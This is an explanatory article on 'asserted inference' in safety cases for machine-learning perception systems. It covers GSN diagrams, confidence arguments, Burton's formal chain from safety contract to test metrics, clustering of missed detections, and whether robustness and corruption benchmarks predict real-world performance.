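# Asserted inference in safety arguments that rely on machine-learning evidence

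## What is an asserted inference in a safety argument?

A safety argument is the structured reasoning that connects evidence about a system to the claim that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Developers present the argument and its evidence together, as a safety case, to assessors and certification authorities. An asserted inference is the claim, often unstated, that the sub-claims or evidence beneath a conclusion are enough to support it. Every safety argument contains asserted inferences, but they are a particular worry when the evidence is a measurement of a machine-learning model and the conclusion is about human safety.

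In a hypothetical example, a car uses a neural network to find pedestrians in camera images. Its developers know that the network can fail on images unlike the ones it learned from, so they add an out-of-distribution (OoD) detector, software that flags unfamiliar inputs so that the car can slow down. On a public benchmark, the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar images. The developers put that score in the safety case and conclude that the car handles unfamiliar inputs safely. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) analyses a pedestrian recogniser with the same kind of safeguard.

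The developers haven't shown that the OoD detector flags the images in which the network misses a pedestrian. Suppose the score is correct and carries over to the road, so that out of 1,000 unfamiliar images the detector flags 950 and lets 50 through. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian in 40 of the 1,000. Anywhere from none to all of those 40 could be among the 50 that got through, so a score of 95% is compatible with the detector catching every dangerous miss or none of them.

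Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the benchmark's unfamiliar images resemble those the car will meet. That is a strong assumption. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists benchmark data sets for novelty detection, which is closely related to OoD detection, among the things the field still needs. The developers also need each flag to arrive early enough for the car to brake, and they have not argued for either assumption.

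### The argument as a diagram

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing such arguments so that a reader can see their parts. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and the Safety-Critical Systems Club now publishes the reference definition, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). The pedestrian case, drawn in GSN, would have roughly these elements:

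| Element | What it holds | In the pedestrian case |
|---|---|---|
| Top goal | The overall claim | The car handles unfamiliar inputs safely |
| Context | Information that fixes the scope of a claim | The car drives on city streets by day; "unfamiliar" means unlike the training images |
| Strategy | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it | Argue over detection of the input and the car's response |
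| Assumption | A statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported | The camera works within its specification |
| Supporting goals | Narrower claims | The OoD detector flags at least 95% of unfamiliar inputs; the car slows in time after a flag |
| Solution | A reference to an item of evidence | The benchmark report; the braking trials |

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal down to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context and assumptions. Solid arrows from a top goal to two supporting goals represent the assertion that the truth of both is sufficient to establish the top goal. The standard treats these arrows as an indivisible group because the supporting goals are supposed to establish the top goal together.

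The top goal in the diagram above can be false even when both supporting goals are true, as the 40 missed pedestrians show. The diagram still looks finished because each claim has something underneath it. SCSC states that the notation only documents an asserted argument and does not establish its truth.

Its guidance calls the most visible version of the fault "leaps of faith". In its example, an author claims that a factory press is acceptably safe and supports the claim directly with the fact that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Readers cannot see how the cage supports the conclusion, so the author should add an intermediate claim that the cage mitigates the hazard of an operator's hands getting trapped in the drive machinery.

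In the press example, the missing step was obvious to the author, who just left it out. The gap in the OoD example is more serious. The missing step there would be something like "the inputs that the OoD detector flags include nearly all of those on which the network misses a pedestrian". Written out, that claim clearly needs its own evidence, which the benchmark score doesn't provide.

### Three kinds of assertion, and what it takes to believe one

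The term "asserted inference" comes from work on safety arguments in general, with no special reference to machine learning. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, sorted what an argument takes for granted into three types:

- **Asserted context:** the background information and assumptions are trustworthy and appropriate to the part of the argument that relies on them.
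- **Asserted solution:** an item of evidence is trustworthy and suits the claim it supports.
- **Asserted inference:** the supporting claims, if true, are a sufficient basis for the claim above them.

In a deductive argument, true premises guarantee the conclusion, so the inference from premises to conclusion would need no defence. Safety arguments are mostly inductive. The person making one asserts only that if the premises are probably true, that is enough for the conclusion to be probably true, and someone has to defend that judgement.

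Hawkins and colleagues mark each assertion with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, on the relevant link of the diagram. To each mark they attach a confidence argument, which explains why a sceptical reader should believe that assertion. The safety argument itself then holds only claims about the system and its hazards, while material about test plans, tools and procedures goes into the confidence arguments. Hawkins and colleagues found that when the two are mixed, arguments tend to ramble and their weak points become easy to overlook. SCSC later included assurance claim points in the third version of its standard, and *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* proposes similar markers to link arguments about a system in operation to those about its design.

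A confidence argument has to show three things:

1. There are grounds for thinking the assertion probably true.
2. The author has identified the remaining doubts, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits. A deficit is a gap in knowledge that stands in the way of complete confidence.
3. Those doubts are small enough to accept.

The last item takes the most work. The template from Hawkins and colleagues requires at least one of two reasons for accepting a remaining doubt. Either evidence against the assertion is unlikely to exist, or the rest of the safety argument would be little affected if the assertion were false. In their running example, a hypothetical insulin pump, one small doubt is whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. They accept it because nobody has reported such defects in the tool, and because tests on the pump as built would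 expose an error in the document.

The same questions give a less reassuring result for the OoD detector. The missed pedestrians may be in the images it did not flag. Nobody has checked, so the developers cannot say that contrary evidence is unlikely. The argument also depends on the answer, unless another safeguard, such as a radar-based emergency brake, would catch the same misses. Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to respond to such a doubt: change the design (add the radar), restrict how people use the system, add an independent source of evidence to the safety argument, or collect more evidence for the confidence argument.

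Some inferences need very little defence. The top step of the insulin-pump argument goes from "each credible hazard is adequately mitigated" to "the pump is adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins and colleagues call the confidence argument for this step simple to construct, because arguing over hazards is a widely accepted strategy in safety engineering. Developers of machine-learning functions had much less established practice to draw on in 2023, when Burton and Herd wrote that the industry had no consensus on which methods suffice to evaluate such a function in a safety-critical setting. This is probably the main reason why asserted inference, an old and general feature of safety arguments, is so troublesome for machine learning.

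### Bad evidence and bad inference

Suppose the testers ran the benchmark on the wrong version of the OoD detector. The 95% then applies to software that is not in the car. This is bad evidence, and Hawkins and colleagues list this kind of mistake among the ways software testing can fail to support a claim. The testers can fix it by running the benchmark again on the correct version.

An inference can be wrong even when the evidence for it is accurate. SCSC's guidance gives the example of inferring that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the vehicle is travelling at 80 mph. The speed reading may be faultless, but the inference fails because the vehicle is on a private road. A more accurate speed gun would not help. Similarly, a rise from 95% to 99% on the benchmark would not by itself show whether the OoD detector catches missed pedestrians.

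Reviewers easily confuse a fault in the evidence with a fault in how it is used. SCSC warns against challenging a valid item of evidence when the fault lies in how the author uses it. In the OoD case, that confusion would probably lead the developers to waste work improving the score.

Whether a step counts as an asserted solution or an asserted inference depends partly on how the author draws the diagram. If an arrow runs straight from "the car handles unfamiliar inputs safely" to the benchmark report, then in the scheme of Hawkins and colleagues the open question is whether the solution is appropriate. If the author inserts an intermediate claim about the OoD detector, much of that question becomes one about the inference a level up, but the gap in the reasoning is just as large. Hawkins and colleagues also say that arguing that evidence is sound is generally easier than arguing that it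 is appropriate, which may be why authors who defend their evidence at length so often defend its soundness.

It is fair to object that a critic can always imagine some circumstance that breaks an inductive inference, which makes "you have merely asserted this" an easy complaint. SCSC concedes the point and asks reviewers to use judgement rather than pursue a deductive proof that nobody can supply. Hawkins and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to defend every assertion in a large safety case, and say the work should start with those that bear on the most significant reductions in risk. A useful complaint should therefore describe a specific, believable situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails, as the private road example does.

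### Harm without a broken part

To describe such situations for a car, engineers need terms for harm that occurs although nothing has broken. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) supplies them in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers hazards that arise from limitations of a function as its developers specified or built it. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as software bugs and random hardware failures.

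An *insufficiency* is a limitation of this sort in either the specification or performance. If the developers require the network to detect "pedestrians" but never decide whether a person on a scooter counts, the specification is insufficient. If they do decide and the network still fails to detect people in dark coats, its performance is insufficient.

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a *triggering condition* brings it out. This is an input or circumstance such as a person in a dark coat stepping into the shadow of a bridge. As Burton and Herd explain the standard's approach, developers try to discover as many triggering conditions as they can and make them safe, so that few remain undiscovered. For a machine-learning model, the undiscovered ones are inputs that nobody considered in the training and test data, perhaps because a feature seemed irrelevant or the environment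 has since changed.

Developers cannot remove every insufficiency from a realistic model, so the standard requires an *acceptance criterion* for each safety goal. This criterion limits the remaining risk, for example by setting an acceptable accident rate. Engineers then divide it among subsystems such as perception to derive the safety requirements on the neural network.

In this vocabulary, the developers conclude that, with the OoD detector running, unfamiliar inputs trigger the network's insufficiencies rarely enough to satisfy the acceptance criterion. Their evidence is the share of benchmark images that the detector flags. But an unfamiliar image need not be a triggering condition, since the network may detect the pedestrian well in a snowfall it never trained on. The network may also miss the pedestrian in the dark coat even when the image closely resembles many it trained on, so a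 triggering condition can look familiar.

### The problem as Burton and Herd state it

Burton and Herd's paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In the closing discussion, they suggest further research on metrics and methods proposed as evidence for the safety of machine learning, such as techniques for robustness, OoD detection and prediction certainty. They write that people who propose such evidence should explicitly consider what they assume about the effect of the property concerned on the safety requirements, and how to demonstrate that the technique is relevant and effective. Otherwise, they argue, uncertainty will remain in any safety argument that uses the evidence. They call this "the problem of asserted inference". The phrase is theirs and not an established name, but the concept of asserted inference comes from Hawkins and colleagues.

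Relevance and effectiveness do not always occur together. A property is relevant if it causally affects the failures that breach a safety requirement. A technique is effective to the extent that it reduces those failures in the conditions where the system will operate. If the network misses pedestrians mostly in ordinary-looking images, even a flawless OoD detector has little relevance to the problem. If it misses them mostly in unfamiliar images but the OoD detector fails to flag those images, the property is relevant but the technique is ineffective. In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a seminar talk on the paper, Burton (2023) used these two questions about OoD detection as his example of an asserted inference.

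The demand falls on the inventors of techniques, although somebody else usually writes the inference into the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias and after-the-fact assurance among the weaknesses of current practice. Someone who writes a safety case at the end of a project, when the model is finished and its scores are good, has a strong incentive to find those scores convincing. Involving the inventors helps because assumptions they had already published would be harder to overlook.

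But the inventors cannot settle the matter alone. Burton and Herd say that the relevance of a property may depend heavily on the application and its context, and the inventor of an OoD detector knows nothing about this car, its streets or its acceptance criterion. The inventor can state which images counted as unfamiliar in the benchmark, and what would have to be true of a perception system for the score to matter. The car's developers have to find out whether it is true of their system.

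## Where is the gap between a model measurement and a safety requirement?

The car's developers need to know how the car will treat every pedestrian it meets, but they can only measure how a network performs on a finite set of images. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, wrote out the steps between the requirement and the measurement as a series of formulas, and Burton and Herd reused the earlier ones in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*. Nobody can put real numbers into most of these formulas, but they are useful because they show where developers replace something they cannot observe with something they can, and what they have to assume each time.

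### From a contract to a test set

The series starts with a *safety contract*, a condition on the system's output that must hold whenever the input meets stated assumptions:

$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M_S(i))$$

$I$ is the set of all possible inputs, and $i$ is any one of them. $A(i)$ means that the input satisfies the assumptions, for example, that the car is on a city street by day with a clean lens. $M_S$ is the machine-learning system, which is the trained network plus any software that checks or filters its output, and $M_S(i)$ is the system's output for $i$. $G$ stands for the guarantees, the conditions this output must meet. The formula means that the guarantees hold for every input that satisfies the assumptions, but the contract guarantees nothing for other inputs, such as those received through a dirty lens.

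The guarantees are hard to write. In Burton's pedestrian example, the system must correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of $N$ images, often enough and with accurate enough positions to avoid collisions. The developers have to set $N$, the range and the accuracy for their own car. Because this guarantee is about a sequence, the input $i$ also has to be a sequence, and a test that scores images one at a time measures a different property.

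No realistic network meets its guarantees on every input, so Burton relaxes the contract to a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i, M_S(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

$P_{ODD}(i)$ is the probability of input $i$ in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. The denominator is the total probability of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions. The numerator includes only those whose output also meets the guarantees. The fraction is therefore the chance that the system meets its guarantees, given that the assumptions hold. $AC$ is the acceptance criterion, here a minimum chance of success, so an $AC$ of 0.9999 allows one failure in 10,000. A failure on a common input lowers the fraction more than a failure on a rare one.

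Nobody knows $P_{ODD}$ for city traffic. Developers instead count failures in a sample:

$$\lambda = \frac{\#\{j : A(j) \wedge \neg G(j, M_S(j))\}}{\#\{j : A(j)\}}$$

Here $j$ runs over the test samples, $\#$ means "the number of" and $\neg$ means "not". The developers then check whether $1-\lambda \ge AC$. The formula no longer contains probabilities, and it weights every sample equally.

They may be unable to check $G$ even on the samples, since a collection of separate photographs cannot show whether a car would have stopped in time. They measure properties $P$ of the network, such as robustness or recall (the share of real pedestrians that the network detects). Burton and Herd describe these only as properties "hypothesized to be related" to the guarantees. Burton gives each property an evidence function $E_k$, which turns a sample $S_k$ and the trained model $M_M$ into a score, and a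 validation target $VT_k$, which the score must reach. The argument then looks like this:

$$\big(E_1(S_1, M_M) \ge VT_1\big) \wedge \dots \wedge \big(E_n(S_n, M_M) \ge VT_n\big) \;\Rightarrow_{ind}\; 1-\lambda \ge AC$$

The symbol $\Rightarrow_{ind}$ denotes an *inductive implication*, which is the asserted inference. It means that if the model reaches all its targets, we may infer, without proof, that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this a "leap of faith" and says the challenge is to find evidence that makes the leap as small as possible.

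The arrow also obscures the move from scores for $M_M$, the network alone, to a conclusion about $M_S$, which includes the filters and checks around the network. And $\lambda$ still counts every input equally, so developers who justify the arrow need one more inference before they can conclude anything about the road.

### What each swap takes for granted

The move from the contract to a set of test scores rests on at least four assumptions:

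1. The samples represent operation. Suppose the system fails on 1% of dry-weather sequences and 10% of wet ones. If 5% of the test sequences are wet, the measured failure rate is 1.45%. If it rains for 30% of the car's driving, the real rate is 3.7%.
2. The properties track the guarantees, so that a network with a better score also breaches the guarantees less often. Recall gives a distant pedestrian the same weight as one in front of the bumper. A network can gain recall by finding more distant people while its dangerous misses stay the same.
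3. The thresholds are strict enough. A recall target of 98% may be more than enough for one braking system and hopeless for another.
4. The set of properties is complete. A network can reach its targets for recall and robustness and still place a pedestrian a metre from where she is standing. If nobody set a target for position, no score will reveal this.

Representative samples are hard to get because Burton also wants samples that can expose failures. A test set full of rare, difficult scenes can do that, but its raw failure rate no longer estimates the rate on the road. The developers could correct for this by weighting each scene by how often it occurs, but they don't know that frequency, $P_{ODD}$.

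The properties can track the guarantees only if someone knows which errors matter. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which estimates collision rates from perception errors, starts from the question of which errors can cause a collision, and in which traffic situations. A missed object is an obvious candidate. Some errors in speed or distance are candidates too, because they also make an unsafe situation look safe.

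Thresholds often have no derivation. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a published safety-case template for autonomous vehicles. The sample claim at the top is that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, and one near the bottom is that an object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images containing them. The template leaves out the argument showing how the detector's performance affects the crash rate, so a reader can't tell whether 87% is enough.

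Completeness is probably the hardest of the four to establish in advance. According to Burton and Herd, developers should choose the properties based on an understanding of how and why the model fails, but some of this may only become apparent during testing and operation.

### One recall score, two failure rates

Suppose a network has a per-image recall of 98%, and the car can brake in time unless the network misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive images. How often will the network miss a pedestrian five times in a row?

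If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing a pedestrian in any given run of five images is $0.02^5$, or about 3 in a billion. But the network might instead miss the same 2% of pedestrians, say those in dark coats, in every image and always detect everyone else. If all pedestrians appear in equally many images, recall is still 98%, but the chance of five misses in a row is 2%, about six million times higher.

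Even a test with a huge, representative sample and perfect labels would give the same measurement in both cases. Whether the car is judged safe depends on an assumption about how misses cluster.

Real networks lie somewhere between these extremes. Let $q$ be the chance that the network misses a pedestrian again immediately after missing her. If $q$ stays constant, the chance of five misses in a row is $0.02 \times q^4$. With $q$ at 10% this is 2 in a million, with $q$ at 50% it is 1 in 800, and with $q$ at 90% it is about 1 in 76. If the acceptance criterion allowed 1 in 10,000, the developers would need $q$ to be below about 27%. They can test that on video, which makes it a much better claim than an unstated belief in independence. The calculation still assumes that $q$ doesn't rise as a run of misses gets longer, but it may well rise, because long runs will tend to involve the pedestrians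 who are hardest for the network to detect.

There is good reason to expect misses to cluster. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that consecutive video images are correlated, and that a standard feedforward network, once trained, is deterministic and has no memory of earlier images. If it misses a pedestrian in one image, it will often miss her in an almost identical image a fraction of a second later.

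Clustering of missed detections matters for driving, too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated an automated vehicle with imperfect perception following another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect, and if they were short enough, the vehicle could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate. The 75% figure comes from one simulated driving task and shouldn't be applied to pedestrians, but the result shows that a per-image detection rate can be a poor guide to collisions.

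The number of missed detections that causes a crash depends on the rest of the car. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car that approaches a stopped vehicle and uses a tracker, software that keeps a record of objects the network has already detected. The tracker loses the object after nine missed detections in a row, and five more then lead to a crash. A different tracker or a higher speed would change these numbers and therefore the recall required of the network.

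Pai does write down the calculation, for an aircraft system that detects No Entry signs during taxiing and alerts the crew. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation. The system processes 12 images and confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. Treating the images as independent, Pai uses the binomial distribution to derive a maximum per-image miss rate of about 0.124, then rounds it down to 0.1 for safety. At 0.1, the probability of seven or more misses is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, well within the objective.

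Pai concedes that real images break the independence condition. He defends the model on the grounds that he uses it only to set requirements, and that developers must verify the system on data that aren't independent. That defence works only if they verify the rate of lost signs as well as the per-image rate. A network that missed one sign in ten in every image of that sign, and missed no other signs, would satisfy the per-image limit but lose 10% of signs, 500 times the objective. Pai's requirements do include the rate of lost signs, but verifying it takes a lot of testing. For 95% confidence, the system would need to lose no signs in about 15,000 independent encounters.

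Salay and colleagues try to replace more of the inductive inference with calculation. Their template starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception. It divides that limit among specific hazards, each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left might fail to detect an oncoming vehicle over several images. Further steps derive limits on single-image error rates, which developers can estimate by testing. Induction remains only where test results support the lowest-level claims. The template still depends on the assumption that other components work as designed and on a guarantee that the list of dangerous misperceptions is complete, but the argument now states both explicitly, so a reviewer can challenge them.

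### From cause to failure

To judge whether a property is relevant to a guarantee, developers need an account of how harm occurs. Burton adapts one from research on dependable computing. A *cause*, such as a gap in the training data, leaves an insufficiency in the network. A triggering condition then turns the insufficiency into an *error*, a wrong output from the network. The error becomes a *failure* if the software that processes the output doesn't compensate for it and the system can then act unsafely.

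For example, the training set contains few people in dark coats (cause), so the network responds only weakly to them (insufficiency). A man in a dark coat steps into the shadow of a bridge, and the network doesn't detect him (error). The tracker has no earlier detection of him and radar provides no independent one, so the system reports a clear road (failure).

Burton's four categories of evidence apply to different parts of this chain:

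| Category of evidence | Where it enters | In the pedestrian case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | Failures of the whole system | Count the test sequences in which the system loses a pedestrian |
| Evaluation of the model's insufficiencies | Insufficiencies and errors in the network | Measure robustness to camera noise, recall by clothing, or the length of runs of misses |
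| Operation-time measures | Between error and failure | Compare the camera's output with radar and count the misses this catches |
| Design-time measures | Between cause and insufficiency | Add training images of people in dark coats |

Counting failures directly leaves the least to infer. But a good system rarely fails, and as Burton notes, the lower the target failure rate, the more exact the estimate has to be. Measuring the network alone is much easier, since a few thousand images may give a usable robustness score. However, the developers must also argue that the weakness they measured produces errors on real streets, and that those errors get past the rest of the system. I suspect this is why safety arguments often include such scores but rarely justify them.

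For operation-time measures, Burton adds a condition to the left of the inductive arrow:

$$OT_k(S_k, M_M) \ge DC_k$$

$OT_k$ is the share of the model's errors of class $k$ that the measure detects, known as its diagnostic coverage, and $DC_k$ is the coverage that the system needs. If the network persistently misses 2% of pedestrians and the criterion allows 1 in 10,000, the measure has to catch 99.5% of those misses, and the car has to respond safely each time. Coverage of 95% would leave 1 in 1,000. The OoD detector's benchmark score can't be used as $OT_k$, because it isn't the share of missed pedestrians that the detector catches.

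Design-time measures provide the least direct evidence about the failure. Ten thousand new images of dark coats show that the developers worked on a likely cause, but new measurements of the network and the system are needed to show whether the insufficiency has shrunk.

The categories also depend on one another. Scattered errors are fairly easy to filter out afterwards, but consecutive errors are harder to catch. For some missed objects, there may be no effective measure during operation. Burton, who tabulates errors, causes and countermeasures for a pedestrian detector, concludes that the design must then prevent more of these misses. A recall target that is strict enough with a radar check may therefore be too lax without one. He expects that no single category will typically be enough for a convincing argument.

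### What a narrow confidence interval leaves open

Statistics can deal with some of the doubt in such an argument. Burton and Herd separate that part from the rest using four levels of uncertainty borrowed from the economist Sheila Dow.

Suppose testers add camera noise to 10,000 images that the network had classified correctly, and it still classifies 9,700 of them correctly. Level 1 is randomness in the world, which engineers can describe by a variance. Here it includes how the noise falls on each image. Level 2 is limited belief in a probability given the evidence, which engineers can express with a confidence interval. If the images are independent, the 95% interval for this robustness score is about 96.7% to 97.3%. Reporting the interval improves on reporting the score alone, since Herd and Burton found in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (2024) that single point estimates of common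 metrics tend to overestimate performance.

Level 3 is about whether the evidence behind the probability is complete and valid, such as whether the images included rain and whether the artificial noise resembles what this camera produces. Burton and Herd also include at this level doubt about whether the chosen properties reflect the insufficiencies that can breach a safety requirement. At level 4, the developers cannot assume that they know how the relevant parts of the world fit together. Burton and Herd's example is an incomplete understanding of what counts as a pedestrian, which may leave important characteristics of people or streets out of the specification.

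Testing 40,000 images would halve the width of the interval, but it would not address missing rain, unrealistic noise or a network whose dangerous misses have other causes, because the interval describes only how precisely the testers know the score under their own test conditions. Even its width depends on the images being independent, which is a level 3 question. The same limitation applies to Pai's sign detector. He calculates that 26,393 independent samples would bring the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true one, with a probability of at least 99.9%. This result is about single images and does not show whether the misses fall on the same signs.

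There is no sharp boundary between levels 3 and 4. Burton and Herd treat each level as a matter of degree, with severe uncertainty at one level passing into the next, and they give no numerical rule for assigning a doubt to a level. Two reviewers could reasonably disagree about which level the noise question belongs to, but they should still agree that a larger sample of the same images won't answer it.

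Doubts at the upper levels call for other remedies. Burton and Herd suggest placing tighter limits on where the system may drive, observing it in operation, and using test results to guide safety analysis. They also suggest simplifying the requirement. If the network has to detect every obstacle, human or not, the developers no longer need to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

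## What does evidence of robustness show about safety?

A model is robust to a change in its input if its output stays correct despite that change. The car's developers might report that their pedestrian network is 94% robust, but that figure could come from any of three tests. In an adversarial test, software searches for the small alteration to each image that most degrades the network's output. Certification proves that no alteration below a given size can change the network's output for a particular image. A corruption test adds noise, blur or artificial fog and counts how often the network is still right.

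### What each test establishes

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the network's output. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an attack as a search for the nearest image that the network puts in a different class from the original. Distance can be measured in different ways. The $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any single value.

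Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack has altered them within a set distance. A stronger attack could lower this score, so the score is only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst possible alteration. Cullen and colleagues recount how researchers have repeatedly broken defences that had resisted earlier attacks.

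Certification gives a lower bound on a model's robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test samples that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no alteration up to a stated distance changes the classification. The model may also resist alterations that the proof doesn't cover.

One common method, randomised smoothing, classifies many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and takes the most frequent answer. That answer stays the same for every image within a radius of

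$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning class's share of the answers, and $p_2$ is a cautiously high estimate of the runner-up's. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the shares are estimated from samples. It also applies to the majority answer, not to a single run of the network, so the car would have to run this vote on every image.

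If pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, and the two shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is about 0.64 in $L_2$ distance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If the light brightens and every value rises by one step on the usual 256-step scale, the image moves by about 1.5. Nobody could see the difference, but the certificate no longer covers the image. Yet the image would stay within the certified region if a single value changed by more than half its range.

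A certificate can also cover a wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which would receive a certificate everywhere but be useless. Certified robust accuracy avoids this problem on a test set, because the testers have labels and count only correct answers. There are no labels on the road, so if the network takes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a certificate computed at that moment may show only that it would make the same mistake on similar images. Cullen and colleagues, who are concerned with deliberate attacks, argue that the only reliable information a certification technique currently gives an operator is that a certificate is missing. A car could slow down when that happens, but there would be many false alarms.

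The robustness proof itself may be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and implementation of earlier certifiers. Better software can remove this doubt about the evidence, but even a perfect certifier would still certify the lamp post classification.

Researchers can certify robustness to changes other than small pixel alterations, but often only over a narrow range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested 100 correctly classified images for robustness to shear, a slanting distortion. The verifier certified 76 of them at a distortion setting of 0.1 and only four at 0.2. Some of the other 96 may have been robust, but the verifier could not prove it within the 20-minute limit.

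The best-known corruption test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of digital corruption, each at five severities, to photographs from the ImageNet collection. Its score measures how often a network classifies the altered photographs correctly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), which introduced the test, says that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains" because the corruptions are varied and numerous. Researchers have since tested this asserted inference.

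### What a safety requirement adds

Suppose the requirement is that the system may lose at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians within the critical range. To get there from a robustness score, the developers need all five of these assumptions:

| Assumption | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes occur in operation | Likely only if someone attacks the car, since random noise rarely produces the worst case | The proof covers every change within the radius, but real changes may be larger | Plausible for fog and sensor noise, if the artificial version resembles the real one |
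| The measure of size matches real changes | Pixel distance has to reflect what happens on the street | Pixel distance has to reflect what happens on the street | Each severity level has to correspond to real visibility or rainfall |
| The test images represent the domain | Needed | Needed, because each proof covers only the surroundings of one image | Needed |
| A stable output is also correct | The test checks this against labels | Checked on the test set but not on the road | The test checks this against labels |
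| The errors counted are the ones that cause hazards | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The assumption about size can be wrong even in physical tests. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements at CARISSMA, a test site with an outdoor rain system. Settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm of rain per hour produced averages of about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. A developer who relied on the settings would claim robustness to 50 mm per hour after testing at an average of about 31. The paper also describes an experiment in which a lidar lost points on its target as the nominal rainfall rose, then regained some at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery partly to different nozzles, which changed the size and spread of the drops.

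Images have the same problem. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving data set with three densities of fog, found that two standard measures of image similarity failed to predict how well detectors performed. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted numerical measure of how realistic fog looks in driving data. Without one, a developer can report that the network tolerates fog of severity 3, but it's hard to say which real fog conditions that includes.

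### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over to real ones?

The largest comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions used digitally altered photographs, and others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a reproduction of the ImageNet test set with new photographs.

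A model that is better at everything will also do better on altered images, so Taori and colleagues subtracted that effect. They defined a model's *effective robustness* as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ predicts the second from the first, using the trend across 78 models that had no special robustness training. A model that merely follows the trend scores zero.

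Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to digital corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on much more data helped in several cases, but the best model only reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

In one exception that matters for driving, models trained on adversarial examples gave more consistent answers across nearly identical video frames, with average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two video data sets. That could shorten the runs of missed detections that make a tracker fail. However, the training also lowered accuracy in general. Among models with a common design, ResNet50, it reduced accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first data set and 0.7 on the second.

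ImageNetV2 is a poor stand-in for bad weather because its photographs differ from the originals only in how people collected them. The result refutes the claim that corruption scores measure robustness in general but leaves open whether artificial blur predicts real blur. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) tested that with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the real blur. One of those methods was to use a larger model, so some of the benefit may come from higher general accuracy, which Taori and colleagues subtract.

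The closest test to the car's problem is Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same data set of ordinary streets. They scored each model on 15 digital corruptions of those streets at medium severity, and again on photographs that other researchers had taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Then they correlated the two sets of scores across the models:

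| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. A corruption named after a real condition need not affect a network in the same way as that condition. In this sample, scores in artificial fog account for about 12% of the variation in models' performance in real fog (the square of the correlation, 0.349).

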